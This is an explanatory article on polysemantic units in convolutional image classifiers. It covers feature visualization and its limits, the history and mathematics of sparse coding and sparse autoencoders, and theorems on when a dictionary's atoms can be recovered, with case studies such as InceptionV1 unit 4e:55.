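# Polysemantic neurons and dictionary learning in convolutional networks

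## Units, directions and dictionaries in an image classifier

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. The layers consist of units, and the obvious way to study the network is to find out what each unit responds to. Often a unit responds to one kind of thing, such as curves or the heads of dogs. But some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to unrelated things, so an observer can't tell from a high value in one of them what is in the image. Dictionary learning methods describe the activity of a whole layer with new building blocks, each a weighted mix of units, in the hope that each mix will have a single meaning.

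### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position. A filter is a small block of weights, one for each number in a patch of perhaps 3×3 positions. A convolutional layer places the filter over one position, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The layer repeats this process at every position with the same weights. Each filter therefore produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, and a layer with several hundred filters produces several hundred channels.

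"Unit" here means one such channel, which is a single filter applied at every position. Many papers call this a "neuron", though some keep that word for a filter at a single position.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for channels. A slice at one channel is a map of where one unit responded. A column at one position is an activation vector, which contains the values of all units there and describes the patch of the image that can influence them. After a ReLU, no entry of the vector is negative.

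### InceptionV1 and ResNet-50

Most of the evidence on polysemantic units comes from two networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network built largely from nine "modules". Each module sends its input through four parallel branches, one each for 1×1 filters, 3×3 filters, 5×5 filters and pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood). The 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with 1×1 filters that reduce the number of channels to save computation. The module then stacks the outputs of all four branches into one list of channels. Interpretability papers name the modules mixed3a to mixed5b. Mixed4e, for example, has a 14×14 grid and 832 channels,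 of which the branches supply 256, 320, 128 and 128. The label "4e:55" means unit 55 in that list. One image yields 196 activation vectors in mixed4e, each with 832 entries, or 163,072 numbers in all.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, whose novelty is the shortcut connection. An ordinary block of layers replaces its input x with some function F(x), while a residual block computes ReLU(F(x) + x), so its layers only have to learn a correction to x. The addition goes channel by channel, so when the sizes match, a unit's value after one block is added into the same-numbered unit's value in the next, before the ReLU. ResNet-50 has sixteen blocks in four stages, which later papers usually call layer1 to layer4. The last stage outputs a 7×7 grid with 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid, and a final linear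 layer turns the 2,048 averages into class scores.

InceptionV1 may not be typical. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used it because its units seemed unusually meaningful, but did not explain why they were. A method that does well on single units in InceptionV1 could do worse in other networks.

### Two ways of looking at a unit

The simpler way is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most strongly. These top-activating images are real photographs, and people interpret them well. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With natural reference images, participants were right 92% of the time,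 compared with 50% for guessing. But the new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, so the test covers the easiest part of its behaviour.

A unit's weaker activations also matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. The 15 images that activated a unit most, the number one popular labelling method uses, accounted on average for 0.258% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.522%, and the top tenth of all images for about 31%. Strongly activating images do have a disproportionate effect, since 15 out of 50,000 is only 0.03%. The measure also adds up absolute changes, so many tiny effects on weakly activating images can outweigh a few large ones. Some of those tiny effects may have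 no interesting explanation, but some clearly do. Unit 136 in layer4 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so anyone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow unit.

A second weakness of top-activating images is that they show only correlation. If every top image contains a skier on snow, the unit may depend on the skier, the snow or the combination.

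Feature visualization addresses this by building an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a procedure that starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The target can be the unit at one position or over the whole grid. Without further constraints, the resulting image activates the unit strongly but is full of fine-grained noise and looks like nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore penalize high frequencies, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation or because the added constraints favoured it, which gives a causal link between the picture's contents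 and the activation that a photograph cannot provide.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit usually produces a single picture, which may show only part of what the unit responds to. For unit 143 of mixed4a, this picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with an objective that also favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated the unit supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

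An optimized image can also blend several of the things that activate a unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) tried to prevent this by sorting a unit's images into clusters and starting a separate optimization from the average image of each cluster. This worked well for units that stand for a whole class. The "grocery store" unit, for example, gave rows of produce from one starting point and a shop front from another. In the hidden fully connected layers of the same network, a variant of AlexNet, the blends persisted. One unit there produced what looked like a turtle merged with a scuba diver, and its top 15 images contained turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the unit might represent "something underwater", but after trying two further methods they still could not determine whether it represents that idea or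 is just an amalgam.

In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants scored 82% with optimized images, well above chance but well below the 92% for photographs. A deeper worry is that optimized images may misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activity that optimized and natural images cause in ordinary networks, and found that the two take largely different paths through the layers. They also added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that made the optimized images show whatever they chose, while the network's ImageNet accuracy barely changed (from 69.1% to 68.7%). Nobody expects such a circuit to arise by accident, but it proves that an optimized image can be completely unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. The comparison in ordinary networks suggests that optimized images are partly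 misleading there too.

A newer kind of check tests whether an object causes a unit to activate by erasing that object from a photograph. *LINE* (2026) did this with an image-generating model, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Without the volcano or steam train, the activations of the ResNet-50 units with those labels dropped to near zero, so the object was necessary for the units to activate in those photographs. The edit cannot rule out that something quite different would activate the same unit in another picture, which is the main question for polysemantic units.

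### Features, directions and three words for units

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A feature may not have a unit to itself. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the units in a layer. A direction is a list of weights w, one per unit, and its response to an activation vector a is the weighted sum w·a. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. Directions can be studied in the same two ways as units, by sorting images by w·a or by optimizing an image to increase it.

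A unit is monosemantic, or "pure", if it responds to only one feature. The curve detectors in mixed3b are the best-studied example. Each responds to curved lines in one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues tested them with photographs, optimized images, artificial curves and an analysis of the weights, but acknowledge that something else might rarely activate them.

A unit is multifaceted if it responds to cases that look different. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. A later unit combines the two, so it responds to images that look different but belong to the same concept.

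A unit is polysemantic if the cases are unrelated, as with 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The glossary of *Zoom In* treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, so distinguishing the dog-head unit from 4e:55 means judging whether the things each unit responds to belong together. This is usually easy to judge, but less so for the turtle-and-diver unit.

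A layer with just two units is enough to show how a feature can lie along a direction that is neither of them. Suppose that fur in a patch of the image adds (2, 1) to the activation vector for each degree of strength, and that a wheel adds (1, 2). Both units respond to both things, so each is polysemantic. Now take a patch with fur at strength 1.5 and a wheel at strength 0.5:

1.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (3.5, 2.5)

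Neither 3.5 nor 2.5 alone is enough to determine how much fur there is. But the direction with weights (2/3, −1/3) gives (2/3) × 3.5 − (1/3) × 2.5 = 1.5, which is the strength of the fur, and it gives zero for a patch that has only a wheel. The network has kept the two features separate, but they don't line up with the units.

In the example, fur has two directions. Fur adds (2, 1) to the layer, while the weights that measure it are (2/3, −1/3). These would point the same way if the fur and wheel directions were at right angles. Fur can be measured exactly only because there are no more features than units. This condition fails under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units.

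### The template A ≈ ZD

The directions were given in the toy layer, but in a real layer we have to find them. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) describes the practical approach as choosing a basis for the space of activations and visualizing points along each basis vector. The units are one choice, and dictionary methods look for another. Nearly all of these methods follow the same template.

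Collect n activation vectors from a layer with c units and write them as the rows of a table A, with n rows and c columns. Then look for two smaller or simpler tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

The dictionary D has k rows, called atoms, and each atom is a direction in the layer. Z has n rows, called codes, one for each activation vector. The entries of a code are the amounts of each atom in that vector, so aᵢ ≈ zᵢ₁d₁ + zᵢ₂d₂ + … + zᵢₖdₖ. In the toy layer, the atoms are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the vector (3.5, 2.5) has the code (1.5, 0.5). Most methods choose Z and D to make the squared difference between A and ZD small.

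*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied the template to single images by flattening the cube of activations into a table of positions by channels. For mixed4e, that table is 196 by 832. With six atoms, Z and D together hold 6,168 numbers instead of 163,072. A person might be able to look through 6,168 numbers, but they leave out whatever the six atoms fail to capture. Atoms fitted to one image do not carry over to the next, so methods that aim to describe a layer in general fill A with vectors from many images.

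A good fit alone proves very little. If D contains the units themselves and Z equals A, the error is zero, but the description of the activations hasn't changed. Any invertible k×k matrix M also turns one solution into another with the same fit, since (ZM)(M⁻¹D) = ZD. The solution a method finds therefore depends on the constraints it puts on Z and D.

In k-means clustering, each code has a single entry of 1 and the rest are 0, so each atom is the average of a cluster of activation vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average vector. Its atoms are at right angles to each other, each atom captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and code entries can have either sign. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in Z or D, so atoms can add to each other but never cancel. Sparse coding uses codes with few non-zero entries and atoms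 of fixed length, often with an overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than the layer has units.

These rules give different results on the two-unit layer. K-means has no code for a patch that contains fur and a wheel together. PCA cannot return both (2, 1) and (1, 2), because these directions are not at right angles. NMF can return them, but it can just as well return the original units, which are also non-negative and also fit without error. Sparse coding favours the two features over the units as long as most patches contain only fur or only a wheel, because it can then represent most patches with one atom instead of two units. This preference assumes that an image patch usually contains only a few of the things it could contain.

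## Sparse coding, from models of visual cortex to dictionaries for networks (1996 onward)

The assumption that an image patch contains only a few of the things it could contain entered vision research as a hypothesis about the brain. Simple cells, a type of neuron in primary visual cortex (V1), each respond to a particular arrangement of light and dark at one place in the visual field, the cell's receptive field. Physiologists describe these receptive fields as localized (they cover a small area), oriented (they resemble a short stretch of edge) and bandpass (they respond to detail within a limited range of sizes). Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the explanation that all three properties arise because V1 represents an image with only a few of its many cells active.

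Olshausen and Field wrote an algorithm to describe photographs accurately and with sparse codes, then checked whether its atoms resembled receptive fields. The test did not involve recording from any cells.

### The cost function and its two steps

For an image patch x, atoms dᵢ and code entries zᵢ, the cost is

E = ‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. The second penalizes activity in the code, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, applied to scaled code entries: |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²). All three penalize a given amount of activity less when it is concentrated in a few entries than when it is spread over many, and they gave similar results. Code entries could be negative, unlike in NMF.

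The algorithm alternates between inferring codes and updating the dictionary. During inference, it holds the atoms fixed and adjusts the code of one patch until the objective stops falling. Each entry grows to the extent that its atom matches the patch and shrinks to the extent that its atom overlaps with others already active, so overlapping atoms compete to account for the same part of the patch. The slope of the penalty also pulls each entry towards zero.

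The update then holds the codes fixed and changes each atom in proportion to the average of zᵢ(x − x̂), where x̂ is the reconstruction. Each atom moves towards what the reconstruction missed in the patches where that atom was active. The method also has to control the atoms' lengths, because doubling an atom and halving its code entries leaves the reconstruction the same while reducing the penalty. Olshausen and Field rescaled each atom so that all the code entries kept the same variance. They updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it settled after about 4,000 updates.

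### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images whose components were known. Each image was a sum of a few isolated pixels, a few gratings, or a few Gabor functions, which are small striped patches that fade out at the edges. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm found the components in all three cases, even though the Gabor functions overlap.

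The real data were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. A filter first balanced the coarse and fine patterns, because coarse patterns account for most of the variance in natural scenes and would otherwise have dominated the squared error. The algorithm learned 192 atoms for 16×16-pixel patches. Almost all were localized, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

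Olshausen and Field then mapped each code entry's response to single spots of light, much as a physiologist would map a cell, and got patterns very similar to the atoms. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with roughly 1.5 for simple cells. This average is near the bottom of the range of 1 to 2 octaves that Olshausen and Field (1996) give for real cells in a companion paper. The atoms were also stubbier than simple cells, with a length 1.3 times their width, compared with roughly 2 times for the cells.

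PCA did much worse. On 8×8 patches it produced patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them resembled no known receptive field. It also produced patterns that looked the same from images with scrambled phases, which have as much coarse and fine detail as natural scenes but none of their edges. PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but lines and edges depend on relations among many pixels at once.

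These results show that optimizing for accuracy and sparsity is enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells, but not that V1 optimizes for them. Olshausen and Field thought that several other algorithms built on similar principles could produce the same atoms, and they said the result should not be surprising, because natural images contain localized, oriented structures. Their model also did not explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or how neurons at later stages respond. The atoms may reflect the structure of photographs at least as much as the workings of the brain, and the same ambiguity arises when a dictionary is learned from a network's activations.

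### Why extra atoms need a sparse code

A dictionary of 192 atoms has fewer atoms than the 256 pixels in a 16×16 patch, although the filtering had also removed some of the finest detail and therefore some of the 256 dimensions. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) focused particularly on overcomplete dictionaries.

In two dimensions, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), all of length 1, can reproduce the input x = (1, 1) in infinitely many ways. The first two atoms do so with the code (1, 1, 0), and the third does so alone with the code (0, 0, 1.414). Any weighted average of these two codes also works, so accurate reconstruction alone does not determine the code. The penalty |z| selects the third atom alone, because the absolute values in its code add up to 1.414, while those in the first code add up to 2 and those in the averages fall in between.

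Without a penalty, an input has no unique code in an overcomplete dictionary, so nobody could interpret the code. But sparsity also depends on the extra atoms. If the dictionary held only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only exact code for the input (1, 1) would have both entries active. The penalty could shrink those entries and make the reconstruction less accurate, but it could not produce a simpler exact code without more atoms.

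The example also shows why inference is more than a weighted sum. The sparsest code for the input (1, 0) is (1, 0, 0), and for (0, 1) it is (0, 1, 0). The diagonal atom has a coefficient of zero in both codes, but it is the only active atom when the two inputs occur together. A linear filter with weights (0.707, 0.707) would respond to each input alone with 0.707. Olshausen and Field pointed out that such departures from linearity could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists measure in simple cells.

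The example also shows how sparse coding can mislead. Suppose the two coordinates stand for unrelated things, fur and wheels, and a patch contains both. The code with the lowest penalty uses a single "fur-and-wheel" feature. The penalty selects the shortest description the dictionary allows, which is the true one only under conditions that mathematicians worked out later.

### From patches to layered models

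Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) introduced K-SVD, an algorithm that made sparse coding a standard engineering tool. It replaces the sparsity penalty with a hard limit on how many atoms each code may use. After inferring the codes, it updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes only the data points whose codes use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and uses the singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits the remainder. It replaces the atom with this direction and updates the matching code entries at the same time. If each code could use only one atom, with its entry fixed at 1, K-SVD would reduce to k-means clustering.

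Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) extended the approach to later stages of vision by stacking two layers of a probabilistic network whose training penalized units that were active too often. Trained on natural images, the first layer learned edges similar to Olshausen and Field's atoms. The second learned combinations of edges, including longer contours and corners, and its responses to angles resembled measurements from V2, the next area of visual cortex. The second layer is an early example of a sparse description of units' activity rather than of pixels, although that activity came from a network designed to be sparse.

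Dictionaries of patches have an inefficiency that matters for convolutional networks. An edge at the left of a patch and the same edge two pixels to the right are different vectors, so the dictionary needs an atom for each. Convolutional sparse coding removes these copies. It describes a whole image as a sum of small filters, each convolved with its own sparse map, and the map records where the filter occurs and how strongly:

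image ≈ f₁ ∗ m₁ + f₂ ∗ m₂ + … + fₖ ∗ mₖ

Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) stacked such models into what they called deconvolutional networks, in which each layer of maps is a sum of filters convolved with the sparser maps in the layer above. A deconvolutional network specifies only how to compute an image from its maps, so finding the maps for a new image takes an iterative search, whereas a convolutional classifier computes its maps in one pass.

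### Encoders that predict the code

That search was too slow for many uses, such as recognizing objects in large numbers of images. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) introduced predictive sparse decomposition, which trains a second component, the encoder, to guess the result of the search. The cost gains a third term:

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ| + α‖z − F(x)‖²

Here F(x) is the encoder's guess at the code, computed with one layer of weights and a simple nonlinear function. During training, the codes must reconstruct the input, be sparse and stay close to F(x). After training, F(x) serves as the code, so the search is unnecessary.

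A sparse autoencoder uses the encoder's output, usually z = ReLU(Wx + b), as the code instead of keeping a separate one. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to lower the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty.

The ReLU is a natural choice here. If the atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the code may not be negative, the value of zᵢ that minimizes ‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ is exactly ReLU(dᵢ·x − λ/2). In this case, one layer of a neural network can compute the code exactly, with the penalty setting its bias to −λ/2. The penalty also makes every active entry too small by λ/2.

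When atoms overlap, a single ReLU layer may be unable to compute the exact sparse code. In the three-atom example, the diagonal atom's exact code entry is 0 for the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1.414 for their midpoint, (1, 1). No ReLU unit can produce these values, whatever its weights, because its value at a midpoint is never more than the average of its values at the two ends.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, showed when a single layer can still be good enough. They assumed that each input is an exact sum of a few atoms with non-negative strengths, that no two atoms overlap much, and that the weakest active strength is not too small compared with the strongest. If the encoder's weights are already close to the true atoms and its bias has the right value, the ReLU layer activates exactly the entries for the atoms in the input, with high probability.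 They also proved that the average gradient of the squared error is close to zero in a neighbourhood of the true dictionary, so once training gets there, the gradient does little to move the weights away.

The theorem does not show that training reaches that point from a random start. The simulations are also an easy test. Their dictionaries have 256 to 4,096 atoms in 100 dimensions, but the codes are so sparse that the formula for the number of active atoms never gives more than about 2.3.

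Papyan, Romano and Elad (2017) applied the same correspondence to whole convolutional networks. They assumed that an image is a sparse combination of convolutional atoms, that its code is a sparse combination of further atoms, and so on. For such data, a convolutional network's forward pass is a fast, approximate way to infer the codes layer by layer. They proved that the forward pass activates the correct entries in each code if the codes are sparse enough and the atoms in each layer overlap little.

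Papyan and colleagues explain what a convolutional network could be computing, but leave open what a particular trained network does compute. Their correspondence holds for networks whose filters are the atoms of a sparse coding model, and training InceptionV1 to name the contents of photographs gives its filters no obvious reason to become such atoms. If the correspondence did hold for InceptionV1, each unit would be one entry in a sparse code. Studying units one at a time would then be the right approach, and a unit like 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, would be an anomaly.

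### Activations in place of pixels

Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) applied the 1996 sparse coding method, almost unchanged, to activation vectors from the layers of BERT, a trained transformer that represents text. They fitted a single overcomplete dictionary with sparse, non-negative codes. Some atoms corresponded to one sense of an ambiguous word. Others, which were more active in later layers, corresponded to patterns that run through a sentence or a longer passage. Two of the four researchers had helped develop the method in earlier work.

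The result means something different when the dictionary is learned from a layer's activations instead of pixel patches. Nobody expects a single pixel to stand for an object, so the pixels themselves are not a serious alternative to a dictionary of patches. But many of a layer's units already respond to one recognizable thing, so a dictionary of activations is only worth the trouble if it does better than the units.

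Squared error also means something different for activations. It weights errors only by their size, but later layers may depend heavily on a direction in which activations vary only a little. Olshausen and Field faced a similar mismatch with coarse patterns and filtered their photographs to correct it. In a network, unlike in V1 in 1996, a researcher can check the reconstruction more directly by substituting it for the original activations, running the rest of the network, and measuring how much the output changes.

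Because of convolution, a feature adds roughly the same vector of unit values wherever it occurs in the image, so one dictionary can be used at every position without shifted copies of each feature.

Perhaps the hardest problem is telling whether the atoms reflect how the network represents information or only the structure of the images. Activations are functions of images, which have sparse structure of their own. An atom for wheels might therefore appear because the network represents wheels as a unit of information that it uses later, or because wheels are common and produce a consistent response in almost any set of filters. Sparse codes could reconstruct the activations well in either case.

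Some researchers have compared such dictionaries with brain activity. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of six vision models, including a ResNet-50, and compared their latents with brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they picked the latent whose response across the photographs was most similar. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the average was about 0.24, compared with about 0.34 for a model fitted directly to predict the scans. Latents that matched face-selective or food-selective regions tended to respond to faces or food. However, Mao and colleagues used each latent's value before the ReLU, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations, so the comparison tests the directions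 the autoencoder learned, not its sparse code. Ordinary units might also match the voxels equally well, so the average similarity of 0.24 doesn't show that a dictionary is needed.

### When the true dictionary can be recovered

Suppose a network builds its activation vectors from a fixed set of atoms. In the classical analysis, whether dictionary learning will find those atoms depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. In the three-atom dictionary, any two atoms are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3.

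Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, restate a theorem that goes back to Aharon and colleagues. The theorem assumes that every data point is an exact combination of at most s atoms, that the codes cover all combinations of s atoms and all strengths, and that the dictionary's spark is greater than 2s. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and produces the same data must then have the same atoms, up to order and scale.

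The threshold is 2s because, if two different codes with s active atoms each gave the same data point, their difference would be a combination of at most 2s atoms that adds up to zero. A spark above 2s rules this out. The three-atom dictionary has a spark of 3, so it meets the condition for s = 1 but not for s = 2. This is why it could not distinguish fur plus a wheel from a single fur-and-wheel feature.

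The spark of a large dictionary is hard to compute, but it is always at least 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms of length 1. This bound is easier to compute but very conservative. If the most similar pair of atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the bound guarantees unique codes only for data points with at most two active atoms.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a uniqueness result that also covers dictionaries of different sizes, whereas the classical theorem compares only those of the same size and sparsity. They assume that at most K atoms are active at once, that combinations of up to 2K atoms never come close to cancelling out, and that the data thoroughly cover every set of K atoms. Under these conditions, no equally well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the data exactly with fewer active atoms per input.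 A smaller dictionary can reproduce the data exactly only if it uses at least twice as many active atoms on some inputs.

Their second theorem is closer to practice, where nobody knows the true number of atoms and the learned dictionary is probably too small. Under this theorem, a dictionary of m atoms still recovers the most common true atoms if it is trained with the right sparsity to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. A true atom is recovered if it is active often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. The data must also satisfy further conditions, including that for every pair of atoms, each is sometimes active without the other.

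If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers only a number of atoms proportional to √m, where m is the size of the dictionary. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, √m is about 360, but the constant that multiplies it is unknown. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations and think the bound can be improved.

Squires and Ravikumar also tested the theory on two models that turn text into vectors, using sparse autoencoders of increasing size. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for PCA. So much of what these dictionaries find does not depend on their size or on the exact data. But they point to earlier findings that the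 same sparse autoencoder can learn very different features from the same data when only the random starting point changes. They also note that the usual assumptions behind sparse autoencoders leave out the spark condition, so the classical guarantee does not cover them.

A dictionary that is too small can have polysemantic atoms. In one of the 4,096-atom dictionaries, Peng and colleagues found an atom that responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. In the largest dictionary, these had separate atoms. An atom may therefore have several meanings because the dictionary has too few atoms, or because each code is allowed to use too few of them, even if the network itself distinguishes those meanings.

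The activations of an image classifier probably do not meet all of these conditions. One problem is the ReLU. Suppose fur raises a unit's input by 1 and a wheel lowers it by 2. The unit's value is 1 for fur alone, 0 for a wheel alone and 0 for both together, so the activation vector for both is not the sum of the separate ones. The theorems assume an exact linear sum, which can hold only where such cancellations are rare.

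The requirement to see every combination of atoms also cannot be met in practice. With 10,000 atoms and ten active at a time, there are more than 10³³ combinations, while the whole ImageNet training set yields about 250 million activation vectors in mixed4e. However, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) proved that a much smaller selection of combinations can be enough, and that some atoms can still be recovered even when the data are noisy and the spark condition fails.

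Features that always occur together are a more stubborn obstacle. If every patch with a car's headlight also contained its grille, one atom for both would fit as well as two, and no amount of data would separate them. Categories within categories are a common case of this, since a network's feature for beagles will usually be active only when its feature for dogs is active too. Peng and colleagues show that a large enough dictionary can still recover when each of the two is active, under adjusted conditions on the data. But the directions stay ambiguous, because for any t ≥ 0

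z₁·dog + z₂·beagle = (z₁ + t·z₂)·dog + z₂·(beagle − t·dog)

Both sides use two atoms, and the atoms are active on the same images. A researcher who identified the second atom by its top-activating images would reach the same answer either way, but an image optimized along its direction could look quite different depending on t.

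## Units that respond to unrelated things: the documented cases (2016 onward)

The main evidence that single units are an inadequate description of a layer is that some units respond to apparently unrelated things. Researchers found several of these units while trying to stop feature visualization from blending different objects into one picture.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, contains hints of units that respond to unrelated things. The nine images that most activated one unit in the network's fifth convolutional layer showed only human faces, but the unit also responded to cat and lion faces. Another unit responded to flowers, although none of its top nine images contained any.

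### One picture for each cluster of images

Nguyen and colleagues set out to make a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a unit. For a unit in the output layer, which stands for one class, they took all of that class's training images, about 1,300. For a hidden unit, they took the 1,000 ImageNet validation images (2% of the set) that activated it most. They computed an activation vector for each image, using the last hidden layer for output units and the unit's own layer for hidden units. PCA reduced each vector to 50 numbers, and t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together, reduced those to a point on a plane. K-means sorted the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and started optimizing the picture from this blurry average instead of from noise.

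The images generated for each class unit showed facets of one concept. Those for the bell pepper unit showed red, yellow and green peppers, those for the movie theatre unit showed rows of seats and the outside of the building, and those for the convertible unit showed cars from the front and from behind. The design made this likely, because all the starting images came from the unit's own class. Across the validation set, which has only 50 images per class, the ostrich unit also responded strongly to leopards and lizards.

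In the hidden units, the clusters made no noticeable difference in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the pictures for a single unit differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they also showed different numbers and kinds of objects. Mixtures of very different concepts appeared mainly in the fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from the whole image.

The turtle-and-diver unit, number 22 in the first fully connected layer, was among the hardest to interpret. The 1,000 images that activated it most also included bells, human faces and trucks. Yet the optimization kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of human faces or of cars. When Nguyen and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to the activation, the round goggles stood out in all four of the optimized images they checked. Bells, heads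 and wheels are also roundish, so a round pattern might explain much of the unit's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues leaned towards the view that the unit responds to a mixture of concepts with one main facet.

Their method cannot be used to determine how many meanings a unit has, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters. K-means returns ten clusters whether the unit has one meaning or five. A cluster may also contain several kinds of image, so a blended picture may reflect poor clustering rather than the unit itself.

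### Unit 4e:55

A clearer mixture turned up a year later in a convolutional layer. When *Feature Visualization* optimized several images at once for unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the results showed cats, foxes and cars. The objective included a diversity term, which compares images by the units they activate together. For each image, it computes a table G with one entry for every pair of units i and j in a layer:

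Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two units' values at one position, and the sum runs over all positions, so G records which units are active together but not where. The optimization adjusts the images to raise the activation of 4e:55 in each one and to lower the cosine similarity between their tables.

Olah and colleagues later argued that the unit does not detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. They pointed to the detail in the optimized images, which contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

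The unit activates for furry legs, which suggests that it does not detect a property shared by cat faces and car fronts. One such property would be two shiny round things on either side of a central shape, like a cat's eyes and nose or a car's headlights and grille. A furry leg has no such pair, so it should not activate a unit that detects this property. Optimizing for such a unit should also produce pairs of shiny round things, with no reason to add whiskers in one place and bodywork in another.

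Real photographs of cats and cars also activate the unit, so the cars in the optimized images are not just an artifact of the optimization. But photographs can't show whether the unit responds to a cat's whiskers or to a property that cats share with cars, so the argument that it responds to unrelated things depends on the optimized images.

The diversity term weakens this evidence. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make images different can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. The term also produces varied pictures for units with a single meaning, such as unit 9 in mixed5a, which gave several types of balls. Different pictures are evidence of polysemanticity only if no single idea covers them, which a person has to judge.

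A more direct test would present the unit with images that have the suspected shared property but contain no cat or car. Neither article describes such a test for 4e:55, and the test could only rule out properties that somebody had thought of.

### When people miss what the cases share

In some earlier cases, researchers initially missed what a unit's inputs had in common. A family of early units in InceptionV1 at first confused Olah and colleagues, who later named them high-low frequency detectors. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Unit 406 in mixed4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves and also, for no clear reason, curves at two other angles. Its top images showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so a tilted circle explained the responses at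 all three angles.

Something similar could be true of 4e:55, but the property would have to include furry legs and the fronts of cars while excluding most other furry or shiny things. Each condition added to such a property makes it more like a list of separate cases.

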